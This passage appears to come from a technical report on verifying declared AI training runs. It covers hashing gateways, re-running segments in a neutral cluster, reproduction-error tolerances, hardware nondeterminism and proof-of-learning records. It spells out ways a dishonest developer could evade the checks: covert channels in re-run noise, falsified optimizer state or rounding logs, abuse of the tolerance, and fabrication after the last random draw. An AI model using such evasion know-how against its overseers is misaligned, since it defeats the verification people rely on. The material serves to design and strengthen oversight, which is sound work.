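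The gateway also removes places where the Prover could hide a message. The sender can partly choose the technical details in each packet's header, such as port numbers, so the gateway overwrites them with random values. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message.

The hashes fix only the chips' inputs and outputs. To check what the chips computed, the Verifier later selects some hashes, and the Prover sends the corresponding inputs and outputs to a separate secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the result gives the same hash. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. When enough checks succeed, the Verifier can conclude that the declared work left too little computing time for a hidden run. This requires a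 good estimate of how much work the cluster could have done, as in compute accounting.

The gateway's main purpose is to monitor a model's answers to customers. If a developer used it for training, it would hash the incoming training data and the outgoing finished weights. It would not record the traffic between chips inside the data center, so the Verifier would still need the transcript and would have to test it with a later re-run. Taps on the internal network could capture more of the computation, but Cankaya and colleagues leave them to future work.

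An undeclared run could therefore take place entirely inside the data center without the gateway detecting it. The gateway is meant to stop the Prover from smuggling the results out, but a large leak remains. Re-running a model does not always reproduce its answers exactly, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and a Prover can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can be hidden this way. In the worst case, a Prover with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could smuggle out a terabyte, enough for a large model, in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would close this leak.

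Storing the records should be affordable. For 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the Prover would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They estimate that this is under 1% of the cost of such a data center, and better data management could reduce it greatly. They also found that if the gateway hashed each token separately, the Verifier could recover the text by trial and error, so the gateway would have to hash longer stretches together.

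Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, since most of the components are already on the market. A full installation would also need guards and inspections to ensure that data can leave only through the gateway, because a Prover could bypass it with a hidden radio transmitter or signals sent through the power lines.

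## Re-running segments in the neutral cluster

By the time of the check, the Verifier has the hashes that the chips logged and those that the Prover computed from its transcript. In an appendix, Shavit describes how a neutral cluster could test whether both sets belong to the same training run without showing the Verifier any of the files. So far, researchers have tried only the re-running step.

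### The procedure

1. The Prover reports the hashes of its chips' weight snapshots, along with hashes of the settings, checkpoints and training items that it claims led to them. It may also have to report the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which helps the Verifier choose where to look. Shavit suggests that the Prover could confirm these distances with a zero-knowledge proof. Measuring a distance takes far less computation than training, so such a proof is more practical here.
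2. The Verifier picks the segments to re-run and a random sample of training items for later rule checks. It has only hashes and distances to go by.
3. The Verifier gives the cluster the hashes of the chosen files, and the Prover brings in the files. The cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage.
4. The cluster hashes each file and confirms that the result matches.
5. The cluster loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment and runs *k* training steps with the recorded batches and settings.
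6. It takes the part of the resulting weights that corresponds to the chip's snapshot and measures the distance between the two.
7. It outputs "passed" if every test succeeded and "failed" otherwise. A failure leads to an investigation.

Chips take snapshots at random moments, so most snapshots fall between two checkpoints. Suppose the Prover saved checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 5,000, and a chip logged its shard at step 4,300. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint and reaches the snapshot after 300 steps. If it continues for another 700, it can also test the second checkpoint. Comparing the result at step 4,300 with the snapshot tests the transcript against what the chip held, and the comparison at step 5,000 tests whether this segment ends where the next one in the transcript begins.

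### Measuring the reproduction error

An honest re-run rarely reproduces the recorded end weights exactly, so the cluster cannot check its result against their hash. The Prover must therefore also bring the recorded end weights into the cluster. The cluster checks that this file matches the recorded hash, then measures how close the re-run came to those weights. Without the hash check, the Prover could bring in whatever end weights suited the re-run.

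Choi and colleagues measure the reproduction error as

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) / 2]

Wᵢ₋₁ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, Wᵢ is the recorded checkpoint at its end, and Ŵᵢ is the result of the re-run. The double bars denote straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the differences between individual weights. The formula divides the distance between the re-run and recorded end checkpoints by their average distance from the starting checkpoint.

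In the toy model, batch B moves *w* from 1.6 to 1.9. If a noisy re-run ends at 1.903, the gap is 0.003 and the average movement is 0.3015, so the error is about 1%. If the Prover instead never trained this segment and recorded 1.6 as both its start and its end, the re-run still reaches 1.9. The gap is then 0.3 and the average movement is 0.15, so the error is 2, the highest value the formula can give.

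The Verifier accepts a segment if the error is below the tolerance, ε. Each re-run starts from a recorded checkpoint, so errors from earlier segments do not carry over. Jia and colleagues note that repeating a whole training sequence from the beginning would accumulate a large error.

Even a well-chosen tolerance will sometimes reject an honest segment. If it rejects 1% of honest segments, a Verifier that checks 29 of them has a 25% chance of seeing at least one failure. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest re-running a failed segment several more times. If the re-runs produce weights that are close to one another but far from the recorded weights, the record is probably false.

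Researchers tested re-runs on GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They added undeclared data to one segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data from GitHub, a site for sharing software code. When they re-ran the segment with only the declared data, the result differed from the recorded weights by more than honest re-runs differed from one another. They warn that the method does not handle small additions, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

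A tolerance on total distance also lets the Prover alter the end weights. If the tolerance is 5%, the Prover can shift them by roughly a twentieth of the distance they moved during the segment, and can concentrate that shift in the few weights where it has the most effect. *OVIG*, which checks outsourced fine-tuning, instead compares the gradients and checks how the differences are distributed. It wrongly rejected honest training at most 0.5% of the time with fixed settings, and up to 1.1% of the time when the same limits were applied to other datasets, input lengths or chips.

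### Joining the segments

A successful re-run does not show that a segment belongs to the same run as its neighbours. The Verifier checks this with the hash comparisons described earlier, between neighbouring segments and between the last segment and the published weights.

A Prover that switches from a permitted run to a forbidden one must declare a segment that leads from one model to the other, and this segment will fail if the cluster re-runs it. Since it is only one segment, the Verifier should not rely on random selection to find it. The Verifier can look for it by comparing the distances between checkpoints, because the distance between two different models is usually much larger than the distance covered by an ordinary segment.

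The joins should cover the optimizer state too. Nguyen and colleagues have the Prover commit to the weights and optimizer state at the start of each segment, but only to the weights at its end, so a Prover could falsify the optimizer state between segments. In the momentum version of the toy model, the second step starts at *w* = 1.6 with a running total of −6 and ends at 2.44. If the Prover falsely records the running total as −12.2, the step ends at about 3. A re-run from the false checkpoint gives the same result, so the segment passes. To prevent this, the Prover would have to commit to the optimizer state at the end of each segment too, and the cluster would have to compare it with the re-run's. *OVIG* does not cover attacks on the optimizer state.

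### Keeping the draw hidden

A Prover that knew which segments the Verifier would pick could train those honestly and invent the rest. The Verifier must therefore keep its choice secret until the Prover has committed to the whole run. In *OVIG*, the provider finishes training and posts its commitments before anyone draws the segments.

Nguyen and colleagues designed a version that saves storage by revealing the draws gradually. After each epoch (one pass through the data), the scientist commits to that epoch's checkpoints, learns which ones the verifier wants, and deletes the rest. The random numbers for the draws come from a source that does not exist before the commitment, such as the next block of a blockchain.

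The weakness is that the total number of draws is fixed. Once the last one has appeared, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. With ten random draws, the last falls on average 10/11 of the way through, so the scientist could fabricate the records for about the final 9% of the run without risk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing each segment independently with the same small probability, so that the scientist learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

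### How many segments to re-run

Suppose the Prover never computed a share *s* of the segments, and that any such segment fails if the cluster re-runs it. A random draw misses the invented segments with probability 1 − s. The probability that *k* draws all miss them is (1 − s)ᵏ, so the Verifier catches the Prover with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If the Prover invented 10% of the run, 29 random draws give the Verifier a 95% chance of detection, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. If it invented 1%, the Verifier needs about 299. When the invented share s is small, the number is roughly 3/s. The true chance of detection is slightly higher, because this calculation allows for drawing the same segment twice, which the Verifier would not do in practice.

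The length of the run does not appear in the formula. Cankaya and colleagues make the same point about random checks on hashed network traffic. The Verifier can therefore save computation by dividing the run into shorter segments, although the Prover must then store more checkpoints. The table shows this for a run of a million steps, 10% of which the Prover invented. The Verifier wants a 95% chance of detection and never draws the same segment twice.

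| Steps per segment | Segments in the run | Segments to draw | Steps to re-run | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 25 | 250,000 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 29 | 29,000 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 29 | 2,900 | 0.29% |

Random draws are much worse at finding a single altered segment. The chance of picking it equals the share of segments that the cluster re-runs, so re-running 29 out of 10,000 gives a 0.29% chance. For a 95% chance, the cluster would have to re-run 95% of the training. This matters little for enforcing a limit on total computing power, because a Prover hiding a large violation must falsify a large part of the record. But inserting a backdoor or training on a small set of forbidden texts may take only one segment.

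The Verifier can improve its chances by choosing suspicious segments to re-run. Navarro, Standing and colleagues, in *Ensuring Trustworthy Neural Network Training via Blockchain*, had groups of verifiers re-run the intervals in which the weights had changed unusually much. In tests on small networks with planted backdoors, their best measure flagged every poisoned interval, and 86% of the intervals it flagged were poisoned. But they treat any difference between the re-run and the record as a violation, so their method would reject honest training on hardware that does not reproduce results exactly.

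A Prover that knows the selection rule can also try to hide its changes. For example, if it adds forbidden data to every segment, all the weight changes grow and none stands out. Choi and colleagues therefore re-run some random segments in addition to the suspicious ones. A few are enough in this case because every segment is false.

### An experiment with complete checks

Nguyen and colleagues tested random re-runs in SciCheck, their system for scientists who verify one another's training. They used three kinds of small network, each with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and one learned to reconstruct images of handwritten digits. The verifier re-ran 10 segments of 50 steps from each submitted run and also compared the submitted run's gradient statistics with those from the verifier's own reference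 run.

The 1,620 submitted runs included honest runs and three kinds of dishonest ones. In the first kind, the scientist reversed the sign of part of the gradients. In the second, they corrupted part of the training data. In the third, they stopped training early and faked the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the run by recording the last real checkpoint again for every skipped step.

SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data. Both attacks affected the whole run, so every segment it drew failed. The invented runs were harder to catch:

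| Network | F1 score | Honest runs rejected | Accepted with 10% invented | Accepted with 30% invented | Accepted with 50% invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics data | 0.966 | 0% | 38% | 2% | 0% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% | 4% | 0% |
| Digits | 0.976 | 0% | 31% | 2% | 0% |

The F1 score combines the share of dishonest runs that SciCheck caught with the share of its rejections that were correct. A perfect system scores 1, and rejecting every run would score 0.40 here. The high scores partly reflect the choice of attacks, because the two that affected the whole run were easy to detect.

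The results for the invented runs roughly match the formula's upper limits of 35%, 3% and 0.1% for the share that escape ten draws. For the cats-and-dogs network, the re-runs alone missed 22 of the 45 runs with 10% invented. In 21 of these, the verifier drew no invented segment. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which training had stopped, but the scientist had computed 35 of its 50 steps, and the error of 0.58 was just within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

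That tolerance is very loose. Nguyen and colleagues divide the gap by the distance the re-run moved, so a segment the scientist never trained has an error of 1. They set the tolerance at ten times the largest error the verifier found when re-running segments of its own honest run. For the cats-and-dogs network, whose computations do not repeat exactly on graphics chips, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84, so the largest honest errors were between 0.5% and 8.4% of a segment's movement. At a tolerance of 0.84, a segment could pass even if most of its recorded movement was wrong.

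Even so, the re-runs rejected about 3% of the honest cats-and-dogs runs. Some honest segments must therefore have had errors more than ten times as large as any in the Verifier's calibration. One reference run is not enough to set a reliable tolerance for such a network. Re-running each suspicious segment several times, as Choi and colleagues suggest, would let the Verifier measure that segment's noise directly.

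Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model, mainly because the reference run is a full-length training run. Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. For the mid-sized physics network, it took 0.38 seconds, compared with 24.8 seconds for retraining. The reference run also contributed little to the result. Re-runs alone did as well as the full system on two of the networks and slightly better on the third, where the gradient statistics caused the full system to reject more honest runs. A Verifier with access to checkpoints could probably skip the reference run and do only the re-runs, if it had another way to set the tolerance.

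Nguyen and colleagues tested only one way of inventing a run and did not test records forged to survive a re-run. The tolerances from such small networks also give little indication of the noise in a model with billions of weights.

### Checking the rules

After the transcript has passed, the Verifier can use the same cluster to check whether the training followed the rules. Baker and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied the tests that define compliance, but the two sides still have to negotiate them.

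To check a limit on total computing power, the cluster needs the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 model, with 124 million weights and about 8.8 billion tokens, therefore took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This total is correct only if the record begins at genuinely random weights, because otherwise the Prover may have left out earlier training.

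To check compliance with a rule about data, the cluster can examine a random sample of the recorded training items. By the same detection formula, if 1% of the items contain code for software exploits, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one item in a million does, the same chance requires a sample of about three million. This check covers only the recorded data. If the Prover trained a segment on forbidden texts but recorded harmless ones, the sample will show no violation, and the Verifier will discover the lie only by re-running that segment.

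The recorded settings show how much of the training used reinforcement learning. For a rule about capabilities, the cluster can run agreed benchmarks on the final weights. Shavit also suggests interactive tests, such as fine-tuning the model on a particular task to see what it can learn. A benchmark score depends only on the final weights, so a false training history does not change it. But the Verifier must confirm that the tested file has the same hash as the model the developer uses.

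Rules can combine several of these properties. In Shavit's example, a model trained with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code must not exceed a set score on certain benchmarks.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists agreements that verifiable training records could support, including limits on model size and minimum scores on safety tests. A less demanding agreement would only require developers to publish their test results. States could begin with occasional checks and formalize them in an agreement later. The paper also proposes matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. If they all match, none of the published models came from an unverified run, and the paper infers that a large secret run is unlikely. This inference is weak when a state trains a model for its own use, because the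 state has no need to publish the model.

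## Why a re-run does not give the same weights

A re-run with the right data, code and settings usually ends at slightly different weights, even though repeating the same arithmetic on the same numbers should give the same result. Some of the difference comes from random choices, which the Prover can record and the neutral cluster can repeat. The rest comes from rounding, which is harder to control.

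### Random choices that the Prover can record

Random numbers determine the starting weights and the order of the data, and they often control dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each step. A re-run can repeat all these choices by starting from a saved state of the random number generator. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, also saves the current position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule.

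The same seed can still produce different random numbers on different chips. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used one seed to generate lists of random numbers on five types of Nvidia chip. The lists were identical up to a length of 40,960. At 40,961 an older chip produced different numbers from the others, and at 69,633 another chip did too. For long lists, the software divides the work among parallel threads, and the division depends on the chip. Srivastava and colleagues avoided the problem by joining shorter lists.

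*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the list, so the 50,000th number is the same on every chip. It also fixes the order of the data, which ordinary loading software may change when the number of chips changes. It arranges the whole dataset into one sequence of 4,097-token windows before assigning them to groups of chips. Window 13 goes to group 5 when there are eight groups and to group 1 when there are four, but it belongs to the same training step either way.

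### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

| Order | First sum | Second sum before rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100.4 | 100 |
| 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) | 0.8 | 100.8 | 101 |

Real chips keep more digits, but the effect is the same. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic, where two orders of addition give sums that differ by about 0.000002. The true sum lies almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so when the program rounds to 16 bits, one result becomes 23.390625 and the other 23.375, a difference of about 0.016.

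A training step contains a vast number of such sums, because each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is the sum of many products. Within a chip, thousands of threads each add up a part, and the chip then combines the parts. Some programs let each thread add its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing and can vary between two runs on the same chip. *DASH* (2026) measured the effect for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. The results of ten runs of the same gradient computation differed by around 0.0001 with ordinary software and were identical with software that fixes the order.

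Different chips divide the same sum differently because they have different numbers of cores and amounts of fast memory. They may also round at different points. Donaghy and colleagues describe two ways to compute *a* × *b* + *c*. Some programs round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default.

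Large training runs add another source of variation because many chips share each sum. Under data parallelism, each group of chips processes part of the batch, and the groups then add their gradients together. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices of a single layer across several chips, and context parallelism splits long texts across them. Changing the number of chips in any of these arrangements changes where the sums are split. According to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the communication software also chooses the order in which chips combine their results, based on the message size, the number of chips and the network layout.

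### How small differences grow

A rounding difference slightly changes the weights, and the next step computes its gradient from the changed weights. In the toy model, a step on batch B multiplies any gap in *w* by 1 − 10η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1 the factor is zero, so runs that start the step at 1.6 and 1.61 both end at 1.9. At 0.25 the factor is −1.5, so the gap grows by half with each such step, and a gap of one millionth exceeds 0.1 after 29 steps.

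The toy model could not learn at that rate, because *w* would also move away from its best value. But in a network with billions of weights, a step can shrink the gap between two copies of the run in some directions and stretch it in others, so the network can learn well while the copies drift apart.

Srivastava and colleagues measured this drift between different Nvidia chips. Each pair of runs used the same software, seed and data order, with the software's deterministic settings turned on. The distance between the weights still grew throughout training. It reached 1.1 on average, less than 1% of the 133.2 measured for runs that used the data in different orders. Even this small difference can matter to users. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that a retrained model may give different answers on individual examples that it got right before retraining.

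Newer number formats make the problem worse. Rhyner and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 language model using MXFP4, a format that stores most numbers in about four bits. They used the same starting weights and batches on AMD and Nvidia chips. Over 200 steps, the losses on the two chips typically differed by 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on program code, and at some steps by as much as 13% and 20%. On AMD chips alone, changing how the chips shared the work during the run changed the loss by up to 4.2%. The Verifier cannot use these figures directly as a tolerance because they measure the loss rather than the distance between weights. But they show that a re-run on another manufacturer's chips could differ considerably from an honest record.

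Starting each segment from a stored checkpoint limits the drift, because the gap starts at zero, and shorter segments give the noise much less time to build up. If a gap grew by 1% per step, it would grow 2.7-fold over 100 steps but about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps.

### Setting the tolerance

To set a tolerance, the Verifier has to know how large an honest segment's reproduction error can be. It can train some segments itself, re-run each several times and set the tolerance somewhat above the largest error. These trials must resemble the real run in model, number format, segment length, chips and division of work, since all affect the noise. The Verifier should not rely on the Prover's measurements, because a Prover that exaggerates its noise gets a looser tolerance.

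A few trials may not be enough to set a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues based each tolerance on a single reference run, then repeated part of their experiment with new reference runs. For the middle-sized image classifier, three of the 45 honest runs failed the re-run check with the original reference runs, but none failed with the new ones. Whether an honest scientist passed therefore depended partly on which reference run the verifier had.

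Too tight a tolerance would subject honest developers to investigations for rounding errors, while too loose a tolerance would let a Prover make undeclared changes. Suppose the Prover adds one secret step to a segment of 1,000 steps of equal size. If all the steps point in the same direction, the secret step accounts for 0.1% of the total movement. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel out, so the total movement is only about 32 step lengths and the secret step accounts for about 3%. A tolerance of 5% would let the secret step pass in both cases, unless later steps magnified the difference. In a segment of ten steps, the same secret step would account for roughly 10% to 30% and would fail.

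Donaghy and colleagues object to approximate checks because even a small amount of data can do harm. They cite research in which a few data points were enough to plant a backdoor. Shorter segments make such additions easier to detect, but only if the Verifier picks the altered segment.

### Repeating the run on identical hardware

If a re-run gives the same bits, the cluster can compare hashes, as Berghoff proposed, and the Verifier needs no tolerance. Any undeclared batch that changes the weights then makes its segment fail the check.

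Fixing the order of operations on one type of hardware makes training repeatable with the least overhead. Common training software has a deterministic mode that does this. Rhyner and colleagues report that Megatron Core, Nvidia's software for training large models, takes only 2% longer to give repeatable results, but the results change if the chips or the way the work is divided among them changes.

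Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning bit for bit on language models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so the experiments are weaker evidence of the resources needed to train a whole model. At the largest scale, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its DeepSeek-V4 model deterministic from end to end, so a leading developer has already found determinism worth having for its own purposes.

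The Verifier can use this approach only if the neutral cluster has the same chips as the developer and divides the work in the same way. The alternatives below cost more but let the cluster use different hardware.

### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let the trainer and an auditor use different Nvidia chips. Both compute in 64-bit arithmetic, although the model needs only 32 bits. The chips' results then differ only in the last few digits, and rounding to 32 bits after each layer usually removes the difference. But sometimes a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds it up and the other rounds it down. In the researchers' tests, these rare cases were enough to make the runs diverge.

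The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded each value near a midpoint. Suppose the program rounds to whole numbers, and the trainer's chip computes 7.5001 while the auditor's computes 7.4999. The trainer rounds to 8 and logs "up". The auditor would have rounded to 7, but it follows the log and uses 8. If the trainer computes 7.1, no chip running the program correctly would get a value above 7.5, so the trainer logs "ignore".

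With this log, every pairing of three chip types (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) gave identical weights. The tests covered the full training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, which has 117 million. On average, the auditor needed only about 25 of the 456 million log entries per step for ResNet-50, and 21 of the 92 million for GPT-2. But the trainer can't tell in advance which entries the auditor will need, so it has to keep them all.

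Each entry has three possible values, so five of them fit into one byte. After further compression, the log took 91 to 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 for GPT-2. Each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens, so at the same rate per token, training on the 8.8 billion tokens that Choi and colleagues used for their GPT-2 model would produce about 310 terabytes of logs.

The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor, compared with a run that did no rounding and wrote nothing to disk. If that run already used 64-bit arithmetic, the slowdown compared with ordinary training is larger, because many AI chips are much slower at 64-bit operations. Srivastava and colleagues left training on many chips at once to future work.

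A dishonest trainer could falsify the log where values lie close to a midpoint, and so choose among several slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let the trainer insert a backdoor of its choice, since every such model still comes from the declared data and settings. *Verde* raises the more basic objection that nothing guarantees the chips' differences will stay within the extra digits.

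### Fixing the order on all hardware

*Verde* instead introduces RepOps, a software library that performs additions in the same order on every chip. In a matrix multiplication, the chip can still compute different entries of the result in parallel, since this does not change their values. Within each entry, RepOps adds the products one at a time in a fixed order. It does not require logs or higher precision, but it leaves some of the chip's capacity unused.

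For large matrices, this took about 35% longer on one Nvidia chip, the T4, and 60% to 70% longer on another, the RTX 3090. For small ones it took about three times as long. The extra time for whole models varied even more:

| Model | Task | Chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
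| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | LoRA fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

These tests used 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time. Developers usually train large models on many chips and use shorter numbers, which are faster to compute with.

When several chips share a sum, software can fix the order by adding the numbers in pairs. To add eight numbers, it adds the first to the second, the third to the fourth, and so on, then adds neighbouring results in the same way until one total remains. Two chips can each take half of this tree of additions, or four chips a quarter each, without changing the additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) uses such trees so that a model gives identical outputs however many chips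 share its layers. The method is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the model's answers and another trains on them. If the two programs round differently, the training uses slightly wrong probabilities.

OPEN-1B extends the fixed order to a complete training run. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on a cluster and published its data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a single Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the same bits. One device is enough because it performs the cluster's additions one after another in the original order. No other open release has come as close to a record that outsiders can check exactly. However, according to Rhyner and colleagues, this method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as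 ordinary 16-bit training.

### Making the sums exact

A fixed order is not enough for very short number formats, because different manufacturers' chips round the intermediate results differently. Rhyner and colleagues avoid this by ensuring that no rounding happens within a sum. If the three-digit machine adds 100, 4 and 4, it gets 108 in any order, since every intermediate result fits into three digits. MXFP4 numbers have so few digits that the running sum of their products usually fits without rounding into the 32-bit number the chip stores it in.

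The CertiSum software calculates an upper limit for each sum from the sizes of the numbers. If the limit guarantees that everything fits in the digits the chip provides, CertiSum keeps the chip's fast result. Otherwise, it recomputes the sum with more digits. On web text, 99.2% of the matrix results needed no extra digits. For attention and most of the weight-gradient computation, CertiSum skips the test and uses the slower exact method.

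The weights and optimizer state were identical on AMD and Nvidia chips after 200 steps of training the eight-billion-weight model. They also stayed identical when Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of AMD chips and the division of work every 40 steps. With larger inputs, training with CertiSum took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than comparable 4-bit training without exact sums, but no longer than the fastest 16-bit training tested. Training on program code took 16% to 22% longer than training on web text, because more of its sums needed the exact method.

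These results are promising, but the experiments were small. The comparison between manufacturers used at most four chips of each kind and processed only 4,096 tokens per step, or about 800,000 in total. The method also depends on short number formats, so it would help less with training in 16-bit arithmetic.

The main approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | What can change without changing the weights | Largest model in the tests | Extra time |
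|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log | Type of Nvidia chip | 117 million weights | 20–40% |
| RepOps | Type of Nvidia chip | 8 billion (LoRA) | 67–374% |
| OPEN-1B | Chip type and number of chips | 1.61 billion | 420–580% |
| CertiSum | Manufacturer, number of chips and division of work | 8 billion for identical weights, 14 billion for speed | 12–61% with larger inputs |

The percentages have different baselines, so they allow only a rough comparison of overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. It relies largely on work on running finished models, where the loss of speed fell from about 61.5% to 34% as the software improved. The overhead for training may fall in a similar way, but it applies to the developer's whole run, even if the Verifier later repeats only a tiny part. Among these approaches,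 only determinism on identical hardware, at about 2%, comes near the 1% overhead that Shavit thought developers would accept.

### Faults in the hardware

Even deterministic software can give the wrong result on a faulty chip. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault changes a result without an error message. Larger models make this more likely because they usually need more chips and longer runs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists ageing parts and manufacturing defects among the causes. Some faults appear only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads, and they can escape the error-correcting codes that normally catch changed bits. A fault may make the loss jump or produce NaN ("not a number") values. The effects of other faults fade as training continues.

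If such a fault occurs in an honest run, the re-run does not repeat it and the segment fails. A Verifier could investigate the failure in three steps:

1. It re-runs the segment on other chips in the neutral cluster. If the new result matches the record, the fault was in the cluster.
2. If all the re-runs agree with one another but not with the record, it asks the Prover to narrow the difference down to a single training step, as in *Verde*'s dispute procedure.
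3. It looks for the first operation in that step whose result differs. After a hardware fault, this operation has the right inputs but the wrong output. If the Prover used undeclared data, the inputs to the step are already different.

The last step is difficult because developers do not normally store the intermediate results of a training step. The Prover could rerun the training step on the suspect chip, where a permanent defect might reproduce the error. But an intermittent fault might never recur, leaving an honest Prover with no evidence. A dishonest Prover could also blame an intermittent fault for a segment it had falsified.

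It is therefore better to catch faults during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* proposes watching for harmful weight updates and recomputing the latest step when one appears. *TrainSDC* checks selected operations and repeats suspicious steps. In tests on two language models with about a billion weights or fewer, it kept the results close to those of training without faults. If the developer corrects a step before saving the next checkpoint, the transcript contains the correct weights and the segment passes.

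Deterministic training makes these checks more sensitive. When a developer repeats a step and gets different bits, it knows something went wrong, whereas in ordinary training a small fault looks like rounding noise. The Verifier could then allow a small number of unexplained failures, based on how often the neutral cluster's own chips make errors. It could investigate any Prover that has more.

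## Telling a true transcript from a false one

Even a re-run that matches every bit shows only that the recorded data lead from one recorded checkpoint to the next. The Verifier can afford to re-run only a few segments, and a different record might lead to the same weights. Choi and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a believable transcript:

- **Faithfulness:** the checkpoints really came from training on the stated data with the stated settings.
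- **Uniqueness:** the Prover cannot find another acceptable record, with different data, that leads to the same final weights, even if it has a great deal of time.

In the toy model, a record in which batch A moves *w* from 1 to 1.9 is unfaithful, because a re-run reaches only 1.6. The developer in the earlier example, who used both batches but reported only B, violated uniqueness instead, and re-runs cannot reveal the omission.

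Researchers later defeated the original proof-of-learning check with false records. Choi and colleagues respond with a rule about random seeds, meant to ensure uniqueness, and with statistical tests of faithfulness that require little enough computation to run on every segment. In the conference version of their paper, they explain that the theory of deep learning is too undeveloped for them to prove a protocol secure against every possible Prover, so they list several kinds of false record and show that their tests detect them.

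### Fixing the starting weights and the data order

A Prover that already knows the weights can search for other data that would have changed them in the same way. At *w* = 1, batch A has a gradient of −6, but so does the single pair (1, 4). A record that listed this pair instead of batch A would pass a re-run of the first step. At *w* = 1.2, batch A has a gradient of −5 and the pair has a gradient of −5.6, so the substitute no longer works. The possibility of such a search is another reason to have the Prover commit to the data in advance.

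Choi and colleagues achieve this by computing the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training items, H is a public hash function and ∘ joins strings end to end. The Prover chooses s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that it can train on the same data more than once with different seeds. Public formulas then turn the seed *s* into the starting weights and a shuffled order of the data. The training program leaves the last items in this order out of training. These items form the validation set, a sample of similar data that the later tests need and that the Prover cannot choose freely.

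The Verifier repeats the calculation from the hashes of the items. It rejects the transcript if the recorded starting weights differ from those the seed produces. This also prevents the Prover from presenting an already trained model as a random starting point.

Suppose a dataset has five texts and the seed puts them in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. If the Prover changes one letter in text 2, that text's hash changes, which changes the input to the outer hash function, and the new seed might give the order 4, 5, 1, 3, 2. The starting weights also change completely. A Prover that replaces one forbidden text in its record therefore changes the order of the others too. In a run with 18 segments, a given text has about a 1 in 18 chance of staying in the same segment, so checkpoints from the real run will not fit the new record.

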